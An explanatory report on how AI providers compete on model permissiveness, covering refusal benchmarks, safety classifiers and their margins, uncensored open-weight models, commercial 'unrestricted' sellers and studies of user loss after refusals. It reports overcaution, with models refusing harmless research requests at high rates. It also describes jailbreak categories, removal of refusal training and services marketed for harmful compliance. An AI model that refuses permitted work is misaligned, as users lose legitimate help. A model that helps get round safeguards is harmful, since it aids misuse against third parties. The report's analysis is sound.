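# Permissiveness as a competitive selling point among AI model providers

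## What does it mean for a model to be permissive?

AI providers differ in how much they let their models answer. In May, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on nine requests that a drug-design laboratory might send, trying each request five times. One asked the model to design a protein that binds tightly to EGFR, a human protein that several cancer drugs target, and to set out the steps for building and checking it. The other eight were similar requests about other harmless human proteins. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused none of the nine, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused at least eight of them in most of its tries.

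A model's permissiveness is the range of requests its provider lets it answer. It is a safety setting, but customers experience it as a product feature, because a single refusal ends the job in an automated research pipeline, where a model runs one step after another. Weidener and colleagues observe that leading developers now compete on it openly, promising fewer needless refusals with each new generation of models. Some companies make a low refusal rate their main selling point. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and people then circulate "uncensored" copies modified to rarely refuse. If customers drift toward whichever model refuses least, a developer that blocks more requests for safety loses business, and its rivals' permissiveness may limit how much it can protect against misuse.

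### Where a refusal comes from

A refusal can come from any of several layers, and the user often cannot tell which. The top layer is a written usage policy, which states what customers may do with the model. The policy cannot block requests by itself, so the company's engineers turn it into training data, filters and account rules, which account for most of what users notice.

Refusal training puts part of the policy into the model. Developers train it on examples of requests it should decline and, in newer models, on attempts to trick it. The trained model may still comply in part. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found full compliance in 17% of cases, partial compliance in 4% and a reply that withheld what the user wanted in 77%. In most of the remaining 2% or so, a filter on the provider's side blocked the request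 before any reply came back. Partial answers matter most for dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate work or harm, such as finding software flaws. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it argued that a strict choice between helping and refusing suits such requests badly, because a model can often answer them safely at a general level. It began training for "safe completions" instead. A count of refusals alone misses these partial answers. In the protein-design test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused only 17% of dual-use requests but gave partial, hedged answers to another 64%.

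Providers also use safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as risky. They run separately from the main model, so a trick that works on one may not work on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version that reads the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text and runs a second check. A blocked request may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback, in which Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answers blocked biology requests in place of Claude Fable 5. A fallback is milder than a refusal, though a customer who pays for the stronger model may not see much difference.

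In an account check, a provider considers who is asking and what they have asked before. OpenAI says on a help page about its GPT-5.6 models that a series of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that look risky can trigger extra checks on every request from that account for a time, including requests on unrelated topics. The company went further with GPT-6 Astra, training the model with a stricter refusal boundary that it switches on for accounts it considers high-risk. Providers can also use checks to loosen safeguards. Under vetted access, a provider offers a version with fewer safeguards only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

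A test of a model is usually a test of the whole service. Of the 2,223 refusals that Weidener and colleagues recorded from Anthropic's four models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, a reference to safety policy. In a follow-up with different instructions, Anthropic's servers returned most of the refusals marked as filtered content. Weidener and colleagues interpret their result as a measurement of Anthropic's access path, including whatever mixture of training and filtering it contains, and that seems right.

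Publishing a model's weights removes most of these controls. Classifiers and account checks run on the provider's own servers, so a person who downloads the model can leave them out. The usage policy remains as licence terms, but nobody can monitor what the user types. Only refusal training is part of the model itself, and the user can alter the model. An open-weight model can still be restrictive as shipped, though its developer can't keep it that way after publication. Among the 16 models that Li and colleagues tested, the one that complied least with harmful prompts (Llama-3.1-8B, at 8%) and the one that complied most (Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, at 38%) were both open-weight. In the protein-design test, NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Super refused 89% of the plainly harmful control prompts and under 1% of the harmless ones.

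### A strict model is not always a robust one

People arguing about refusals often confuse the refusal threshold with robustness. The refusal threshold is the level of apparent risk at which a model or its filters decline a request made openly. Robustness is how well a refusal holds when someone tries to get round it by disguising the request or trying repeatedly. Such attempts usually involve a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have blocked. The table gives a plausible kind of product for each combination of threshold and robustness.

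| | Robust | Fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict** | A frontier model on general sale whose classifiers block most security and biology work, with staff who patch new jailbreaks | A chat assistant with heavy refusal training and no other layer, which declines anything with an alarming word in it but answers once the user rephrases |
| **Permissive** | An assistant that discusses nearly everything and guards a few catastrophic subjects, such as biological weapons, with dedicated classifiers | A cheap hosted model with light refusal training and no classifiers |

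Uncensored models fit the table badly. They have a threshold, a very high one, but hardly any refusals left whose strength anyone could test.

The two properties need different measurements. To measure the threshold, a tester sends ordinary requests and counts how many the model declines. A harmless request that the system refuses or blocks is a false positive. To measure robustness, the tester attacks the model. One of the evaluations in the GPT-6 Astra card gives an attacker *n* attempts, lets it adapt to the model's replies, and credits the model only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. This standard is hard to meet because even a model that withstands 99% of attempts would, if the attempts were independent, withstand a hundred in a row only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power).

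Even for the threshold alone, one refusal rate is a poor summary, because it does not show whether the model declines the right things. Weidener and colleagues wrote each protein-design task in three versions that differed only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous but common pathogen such as tuberculosis, or a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled agents. They then computed Youden's *J*, a standard statistic for how well a test separates two groups:

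*J* = (share of dual-use requests refused) − (share of harmless requests refused)

A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. Some of their results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | *J* | Plainly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
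| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.004 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 looks like the most cautious model in the table, but it barely distinguishes one request from another. However, the statistic *J* counts every refusal of a dual-use request as a success, even though those prompts described legitimate research, and a protein that binds a toxin might well be the start of an antidote. If models should help with such work, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is better calibrated than its *J* suggests, because it refused nearly all of the 15 plainly harmful control prompts and very few of the harmless ones. Any such score depends on a policy judgment about which requests a model should refuse.

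### Why protection costs harmless requests

Threshold and robustness are separate properties, but developers who want more robustness often set a stricter threshold. They do this because classifiers score requests by how risky they look, and some dangerous requests look mild, particularly when someone has disguised them. If the classifier blocks only what looks clearly dangerous, those requests get through.

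Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the usual remedy. The company deliberately tunes its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this band of blocked requests the safety margin. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5, which launched in June 2026 under unusually heavy restrictions, than for any earlier model.

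The margin blocks harmful requests that the classifier rates as slightly safer than they are, and it also limits the effect of weak jailbreaks. Without a margin, a trick that makes a request look slightly safer could be enough to get a harmful request through. With one, the same trick only unblocks a request in the outer part of the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Its more serious categories are the narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and the universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them. A wide margin makes the serious kinds harder to find, because the attacker has to make a harmful request look much safer than it is, but it cannot rule them out. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

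A wider safety margin means more false refusals for ordinary users, and how many more depends on how well the classifier sorts requests in the first place. In the protein-design test, the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 33.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with 4.7, while refusals of dual-use requests stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration with no gain in safety. That is correct for requests sent openly. But a wider margin, if Anthropic introduced one, would improve safety only under attack, and the benchmark contains no attacks, so it can't show whether the extra strictness helped.

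The trade-off between safety and answering harmless requests can also vary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones, as better training should allow. In biology, the model followed the older pattern of becoming much safer but refusing slightly more harmless prompts.

### Three ways to refuse less

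When a provider announces fewer refusals, one of three things may have happened, and they have very different consequences for safety.

A provider may make a model more permissive by changing its policy to allow kinds of request it used to prohibit. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic began letting general users search for software vulnerabilities with Claude Fable 5.1, though not write code to exploit them. Such a change can be sensible or reckless, but at least outsiders can see it and argue about it.

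A model may become more permissive because it has learned to recognise harmless requests more accurately. The policy stays the same, but the classifier gets better at applying it. The clearest published case is Anthropic's biology update of August 2026. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, took comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In its tests, the number of biology-related requests that fell back to a weaker model dropped by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolbook biology now mostly go through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

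Alternatively, the company may have moved the threshold and accepted that the model will miss more harmful requests. No company advertises this, and it can also happen without anyone choosing it. On the biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, which score the models without their classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 at answering harmless prompts (0.989 against 0.917) and slightly worse at responding safely to the most severe ones (0.943 against 0.958). Most of that difference looks like better recognition. The small drop on severe prompts is consistent with tolerating more misses, but it could also be noise.

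When a provider's safeguards intervene less often, outsiders can't easily tell whether the policy allows more, the classifiers are more precise, or the provider tolerates more misses. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* credits its new cybersecurity safeguards with about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. It attributes the drop partly to the new permission for finding vulnerabilities and partly to more precise classifiers, without saying how much each contributed. Elsewhere, the same page describes the figure as 60% fewer false positives, which is imprecise because the classifier was not making a mistake when it blocked requests the old policy meant to block. For the biology update, Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no miss rates from before and after the change, and its diagram shows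 the boundary moving into the former safety margin. Distinguishing better recognition from a greater tolerance for misses requires both error rates, but companies usually publish only the one that makes them look better.

### Permissive about what?

A provider can loosen its restrictions in one domain and tighten them in another, sometimes in the same release. Arguments about permissiveness most often concern political speech, sexual content, cybersecurity and biology. The harms in these domains have little in common. An offensive opinion and a working exploit call for different safeguards, and how a company treats the first is weak evidence of how it treats the second.

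The difference between refusing political questions and refusing biology requests is clearest in Chinese models. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, whom Weidener and colleagues cite, found that models from China refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese far more often than models from elsewhere. In protein design, country of origin did not predict refusal rates. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, refused 0.6% and 94.6% of all requests, respectively.

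OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows a model becoming stricter on cybersecurity and slightly looser on sexual content. The new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and OpenAI concedes that they also hinder harmless users. After replaying past conversations with the new model, OpenAI forecast that replies breaking its rules on sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. That rate is still low, and the increase is a test result rather than a stated change of policy. OpenAI also applies tighter limits on sexual content to users it believes are under 18. Fable 5.1 similarly treats cybersecurity and biology differently. Its general users may now look for vulnerabilities, but life-sciences research still goes to a weaker model unless the customer has vetted access.

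Averages across models also vary by domain. Li and colleagues found that models withheld what the user asked for in 95% of prompts about violent crime and 92% of those about sex-related crime, but in 47% of those seeking specialised advice. Refusal rates can also vary within a domain. In harmless protein design, Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme.

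## Who sells models with fewer restrictions?

The market for permissive models grew out of a hobby. In 2023 Eric Hartford, a software engineer, began publishing altered copies of open chat models, and defended them in his blog post *Uncensored Models*. Developers had trained many open models then on answers from ChatGPT, including its refusals, so the models picked up OpenAI's judgments about what to decline. Hartford objected that those judgments reflected American culture, and that other groups should have models that suit them. He complained that refusals got in the way of ordinary work, such as writing a novel whose characters do terrible things, and he thought a program running on his own computer should do what he asked. He also argued that developers who want to add their own rules need a model that doesn't already contain somebody else's. He accepted that people could do harm with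 his models, but told users that they were responsible for the output, as they would be for what they did with a knife or a car.

Later that year he started Dolphin, a family of general-purpose models without the usual refusals. By 2025 its makers were pitching it to businesses. FriendliAI's *What is Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition?* reproduces their description of one release, in which they complain that the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini control the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour) and sometimes change or retire versions without notice, which breaks customers' software. Any open-weight model avoids both problems, even one that refuses requests, but Dolphin also appeals to customers by letting them set the ethical limits. Featherless' *Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition* (2025), a listing from another company that hosts the model, presents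 Hartford's engineering argument as a product feature: users can define the model's values through the system prompt.

### How many uncensored models are there?

Refusal training is easy to remove from an open-weight model, and more than a thousand accounts have published models without it. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, Garcia, May and colleagues (2026) counted these models for the AI security firm 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese and Japanese, and checked everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidates, then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and discard 30% as false hits. The rest included 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers, 547 blends of several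 models, and 178 harmful datasets.

Garcia and colleagues did not check GPT-5's sorting by hand or measure how often it was wrong. They counted repositories, the separate listings on the site, so the same model can appear more than once, but they missed private collections, direct downloads and Chinese hosting sites. Their numbers show that there are thousands of these models, but are too rough to support a much more precise estimate.

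Output rose sharply after late 2025, when a free tool appeared that automated the work. Producers published about 89 original models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The tool probably doesn't explain all of the increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026, and if that share held throughout, people were still making about 155 models a month in other ways, well above the earlier average. Some of that growth may have started before the tool appeared, because a 22-month average wouldn't show a rise towards the end. The tool also brought in newcomers, and the number of accounts producing such models grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

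Most producers (61%) published a single model. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The busiest of the three takes requests from users. Garcia and colleagues argue that deleting an original does little to reduce supply, since an average of 2.4 compressed copies exist elsewhere. But the copies are very unevenly distributed. About 1,800 come from one producer's 192 models, and the other models average fewer than two copies each. Popular models would survive a deletion, but an obscure one might well disappear if its account were removed.

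The repositories build on models from mainstream developers. Western models, chiefly Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral, are the basis for 57% of them, and Chinese models for 38%. The Chinese share of new repositories rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. Garcia and colleagues attribute the rise to availability, because Alibaba's Qwen models are popular with people who build on open weights in general, including those who remove refusals. About 41% of the repositories hold models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop and far below the strongest models on sale.

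To check whether people use these models, the team also searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Developers were creating about 30 such applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The rise started before the automated tool appeared and coincided with the growth of a model registry that lets developers install a model with one command. Thirty percent of the applications use Dolphin models, mainly because that registry offers them by default. Developers seem to pick whichever uncensored model is easiest to install, so a few convenient models probably matter more than the thousands of others.

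Garcia and colleagues classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. They called the rest ambiguous. They had no category for harmless applications, so even a program that uses an uncensored model to process documents counts as ambiguous. Such programs make up 16% of the applications, and general chatbots another 37%. Most of the applications also look tiny. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of seven each. More than a third of those stars went to applications built on one producer's models. The 411 malicious applications are evidence of harmful intent, but few of them are likely to be criminal services with many users.

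### Why an earlier study counted three times as many

A year earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that Hugging Face hosted 11,598 uncensored models, more than three times the 3,471 originals in the later count. They mapped 17,104 models and the datasets behind them, linking any two where one had been made from the other. They labelled a small set by hand and trained a program to infer the rest from these links rather than from names and descriptions, which are often incomplete. If someone takes a model without safeguards and trains it on data stripped of refusals, the result is probably uncensored too, even when its name doesn't indicate it.

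| | Garcia and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main figure | 3,471 originals, within 12,360 repositories | 11,598 models |
| What counts as uncensored | Someone deliberately removed the safety behaviour | The model lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had them |
| Compressed copies and blends | Counted separately | Included |
| Search method | Keywords and known producers | Links between models and datasets |
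| Human check | None | A random sample of 84, all confirmed |
| Period | January 2024 to March 2026 | Includes models from 2023 |

Most of the gap comes from how the two counts treat copies. Adding copies, blends and datasets to the later count gives 12,360, close to the earlier total. The match is partly luck, because the two collections differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues included base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to behave as assistants. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had no refusals to remove. Garcia and colleagues excluded base models and everything from before 2024, but they covered the busy months of 2025 and early 2026.

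A keyword search finds models advertised as uncensored but misses those that aren't. Inference from links can find those too, but it may wrongly include a model because of the models it was derived from. A check of 84 randomly sampled models found no errors, which suggests that this risk was small and the true error rate is probably below 4%. However, the check only confirms that the models lack safeguards in the study's broad sense, not that someone removed them.

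The breadth of the definition matters most for claims about use. Lin and colleagues report that 25 of their models each had more than a million downloads, and that one, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had more than 19 million. But developers download that model as a starting point for all sorts of projects, so its popularity is weak evidence of demand for models that don't refuse. Garcia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, which found 8,608 models sold or shared as uncensored and reported that such models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

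### From hobby to business

Lin and colleagues also examined 188 web applications listed in seven directories of AI tools and identified 52 that used uncensored models, for purposes such as erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and hacking. One of them, the companion site Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Even if all 14,000 paid, the site's revenue from them would be about $280,000 a month.

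Venice.ai is much larger. Erik Voorhees, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and Jesse Proudman founded it in 2024 as a private and unrestricted alternative to ChatGPT. According to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026), the company has more than 3.5 million registered users and became profitable in the first quarter of 2026. The Block's *Venice AI raises $65 million Series A at $1 billion equity valuation* (2026) reports annualized revenue of more than $70 million. Venice earns money from subscriptions and from developers who pay to use its API, and it issues a cryptocurrency that reserves computing capacity. Voorhees hopes to reach at least a few hundred million people.

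Venice commissioned Dolphin's creator to build a model based on one of Mistral's, and made it the default for all users under the name Venice Uncensored. The company reports that the model refuses 2.2% of the time. Garcia and colleagues found a current version priced at $0.20 per million input tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill), a role-play version at $0.50, and separate models for sexual images. The role-play model's makers say on its Hugging Face page, *Venice Role Play Uncensored GGUF*, that they wanted the most uncensored version possible for Venice's character chats. Other people have since made 73 more copies of the commissioned model, which now circulate among hobbyists' models.

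Venice admits that its lighter restrictions raise questions about misuse and says it builds in some safeguards against illegal activity, though SiliconANGLE does not say what they are. Users can choose from more than 200 models with different levels of moderation. These include OpenAI and Anthropic models that Venice reaches through those companies' servers, where the companies' filters still apply.

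That mixture makes it hard to say how much of Venice's success comes from permissiveness. Some customers want privacy, some want many models in one subscription, and some hold the cryptocurrency. Revenue is about $20 a year per registered user, so most of the 3.5 million probably pay nothing. Venice's volume of 1.3 trillion tokens a month is also small by industry standards. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers, at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Venice's daily traffic in July was less than 0.2% of that.

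Abliteration.ai, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells to professionals. At the end of August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 altered to remove refusals. The Chinese company Z.ai had released the original open-weight model the same month. In *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, Wright (2026) quotes Abliteration.ai's slogan, AI that "doesn't say no", and its promise that the model will do offensive cybersecurity work that other models refuse. The company says the alteration leaves GLM-5.3's abilities unchanged, though removing refusals can make a model less capable.

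Abliteration.ai's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists the company's target customers: security teams that test systems by attacking them, trust-and-safety departments, machine-learning researchers, companies that need training data, and defence and government contractors. Its documentation, *Unrestricted LLM API Platform*, adds medical and pharmaceutical researchers and creative and publishing teams. The service accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so customers can switch with very little work. The home page's search keywords, which visitors don't normally see, include "claude refused prompt alternative" and the same phrase for OpenAI, so the company evidently hopes to attract people just after a refusal.

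A spokesperson told Wright that Abliteration's models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. The models can't produce images or video. Beyond that, the company leaves the rules to its customers, under the motto "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." A customer can write a policy that allows, refuses, rewrites or redacts each request, or passes it on for review, and can keep a log of the decisions. In the company's demonstration, the system drafts attack code for a security team and refuses to help someone harass a colleague. Such a policy would help an employer control staff, but it offers no protection against a customer who means harm, since that customer writes the policy.

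Wright gives no figures for Abliteration's users or revenue. Orrevan, a reseller with servers in Frankfurt, charges $4.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for the GLM-5.3 version on its site, *Private Intelligence*. An altered copy of GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter model, costs $0.30 and $1.20. Abliteration can't do much to keep competitors out, because anyone may alter the same open-weight model. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* already offers altered versions of GLM-5.3 from several hosts under one name and lets customers choose between them by price. Companies in this position have to compete on hosting, privacy or policy tools, since customers can get models with the refusals removed elsewhere.

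Several smaller sellers aim at consumers. Unbottled.ai promotes its *Uncensored AI Chat* as "AI that doesn't tell you what to think", although only 15 of its 128 models are uncensored. Alby advertises access without sign-up or identity checks, but warns that providers can suspend people for unlawful use. Downing (2026) reports in *PewDiePie unveils ‘uncensored’ Ajax AI model built to run on home PCs* that the YouTube star unveiled Ajax, an "uncensored" model for home computers, in October 2026. PewDiePie says that OpenAI banned him twice over distillation, or training a model on another model's output. Among the large developers, xAI has given its Grok models a similarly permissive image.

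### What the sellers argue, and how critics reply

Sellers still rely heavily on Hartford's claim that users should decide what a model may discuss. Voorhees describes Venice's mission as protecting intelligence from surveillance and censorship. The argument for user choice is strong for opinions, fiction and sexual content between adults, where a refusal mostly reflects the provider's taste or its worries about publicity. It is much weaker for help with fraud or malware, because the victims have not consented. Owning a computer does not settle what someone may do to other people with it. Sellers partly concede this by keeping a few prohibitions of their own.

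People doing legitimate work do have reason to complain about refusals. Security teams need working attacks to test their defences, and a company training a classifier to recognise harassment needs many examples of harassment. Wright notes that when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. In their protein-design test, Weidener and colleagues found similar errors in several mainstream models.

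But Abliteration has advertised how few harmful requests its model refuses, whereas a seller trying to remove false positives would measure refusals of harmless ones. Social Keyboard's *Uncensored LLM API Platform* (2025), an earlier documentation page from the company behind the service, lists scores for knowledge and mathematics along with 3 refusals on a set of 100 harmful prompts. By that measure, a model improves whenever it agrees to something harmful. A trust-and-safety team might want such a model, but so would a criminal, and the figure does not distinguish between them.

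Wright calls it reckless to respond to excessive refusals by abandoning safeguards. Intermediate options include more accurate classifiers and versions that large developers offer to vetted customers. The sellers could reply that vetting takes time and that some honest customers fail it. Alby advertises that it has no approval queue. A security researcher with a deadline may well prefer such a service, but without vetting, the seller can rely only on the customer's claim that the work is legitimate.

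Other critics worry about the market as a whole. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host whom Wright quotes, called Abliteration's launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicted a grey market of companies selling altered versions of the same models. Evidence from the resellers indicates that this market already exists. Chris McGuire, who studies technology and China at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that American companies are selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. No US federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards, and Wright reports that the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempts open-source ones. McGuire's objection is much stronger for an altered GLM-5.3 that anyone can rent than for a small uncensored model on a laptop, because it depends on how dangerous the models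 are in practice.

Venice promotes itself mainly on privacy. Proudman points out that people now ask chatbots about their health, legal troubles and relationships, and that a breach, a subpoena or one disgruntled employee could expose everything. Venice says it keeps no prompts on its servers and stores conversations on the user's own device. In Chris (2025), an interview on a bitcoin site, the company acknowledged that it knows a customer's email and internet address.

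A provider can sell privacy without permissiveness, however, and vice versa. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, in which a prompt is sent encrypted to a protected machine and only the approved code running there can read it. Anthropic has published a paper on the same idea. The approved code could include a safety classifier. If the large developers adopt private inference, people who chose Venice for privacy alone will have less reason to stay. A provider that promises privacy may also fail to deliver it. Miller describes a campaign in which a researcher planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including one that offers only private inference.

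A provider that stores no prompts can't detect some kinds of misuse, because they only become apparent when it reviews an account's past requests, as OpenAI's account checks do. Venice could filter each prompt as it arrives and still keep its promise to store nothing, but it couldn't detect patterns across prompts.

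## Do users leave when a model refuses?

Abliteration.ai's search keywords target people whose request another model has just refused. It is hard to measure how many of them are ready to leave, because people who meet refusals differ from people who don't. Someone who sends a chatbot a risky request is less likely to keep chatting regardless of the reply, so simply comparing the two groups would attribute departures to refusals that would have happened anyway. A provider could run a controlled experiment, but it would have to answer some risky requests on purpose.

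Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, avoids this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' replies. Chatbots generate their replies partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request, for an invented episode of *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog, appears word for word in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4, which refused nine times and complied once. If chance determines who gets the refusal, any difference in what users do next is probably due to the refusal.

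Kireyev took public logs of real conversations and used a language model to label whether the first reply in each was a refusal. The outcome was whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev kept only prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool rated as at least slightly risky, because refusals are concentrated there. For each remaining conversation, statistical models used the prompt's content and risk score to estimate the chance of a refusal, and the chance that the user would continue after a refusal or after an answer. The result is an average over the conversations that the model refused, corrected for prediction errors by checking what users with similar prompts actually did:

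*effect* = average of (chance of continuing if refused − chance of continuing if answered)

In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, for instance, the user left, but would have had an estimated 29% chance of continuing if the model had answered.

Users who sent risky prompts to Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The gap fell to 3 points when Kireyev compared similar prompts. This comparison still assumes that nothing beyond the prompt's content and risk score affects both the refusal and the user's next step. A hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to overturn six of the 13 most precise estimates, but a weaker one could overturn the other seven.

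### About half the estimates show a loss

The logs cover 354,127 conversations with 15 models on two free sites between 2023 and mid-2025. LMSYS was a demonstration site for trying different chatbots, and WildChat gave access to OpenAI's models. Kireyev drew both ordinary conversations and an extra sample of risky prompts from WildChat.

| Model | Traffic | Change in users who continue (points) | 95% range |
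|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky sample | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky sample | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, ordinary | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky sample | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
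| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, ordinary | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky sample | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (base model) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky sample | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven estimates show a clear loss, of 3 to 17 percentage points, in the share of users who continue after a refusal, and six show no clear effect. Many of these users would have stopped after one reply anyway, so the losses are larger as a share of those who would have continued. Kireyev's error analysis implies that in the seven clear cases, refusals prevented between 24% and 51% of the continuations that answers would have produced.

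The six unclear results differ in how large a loss they rule out. The range for GPT-4.1-mini, the newest model in the set, is narrow enough to exclude a loss of even one point, while the range for GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts includes a loss of 11 points. Some estimates also depend on how one defines a refusal. When Kireyev used a different model to label the replies, the loss for Vicuna-13b was no longer significant, and the Llama base model showed a loss of 2.4 points. The conclusions for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Vicuna-33b did not change.

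The loss depends on the users as well as the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in ordinary traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, users may even have been more likely to continue after a refusal, but most of them were retrying the refused request. Across the 13 estimates, 58% of users' messages after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. Many people who stayed were still unhappy with the refusal, so the loss figures probably understate how much refusals annoyed users.

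However, these figures could easily overstate lost business. A user who opens a new chat and sends the same prompt again counts as having left the first chat. In an example from Kireyev, a user submitted the same prompt twice in a month, abandoned the conversation where the model refused, and continued the one where it answered. In the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo sample, 93% of conversations came from internet addresses that appear more than once, so returning users were the norm. Both sites were also free, so users had no subscription to cancel. Kireyev warns that the sites' users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and that the figures shouldn't be applied directly to consumer products.

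Refusals were also rare in the ordinary GPT-4o traffic, where the model refused 540 risky prompts in 14,848 conversations. A loss of 7.6 points on those 540 comes to about 41 conversations, or roughly 3 in 1,000. A company would hardly notice that loss if the refusals were spread evenly across its users, but it might if the model repeatedly refused the same people.

Little is known about how often users who abandon a conversation go on to abandon the product. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Chi-Hsun Li and colleagues, in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange. But those failures were misunderstandings rather than safety refusals, and some of the customers may have been about to leave anyway. The risk of losing users is probably greatest for companies that build companion or role-play apps on another company's model, because their users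 send many sensitive prompts and the app maker can't adjust the model's refusals. If users leave, the app maker may switch to a more permissive model, and the original provider would then lose the whole account.

### Why votes exaggerate the cost

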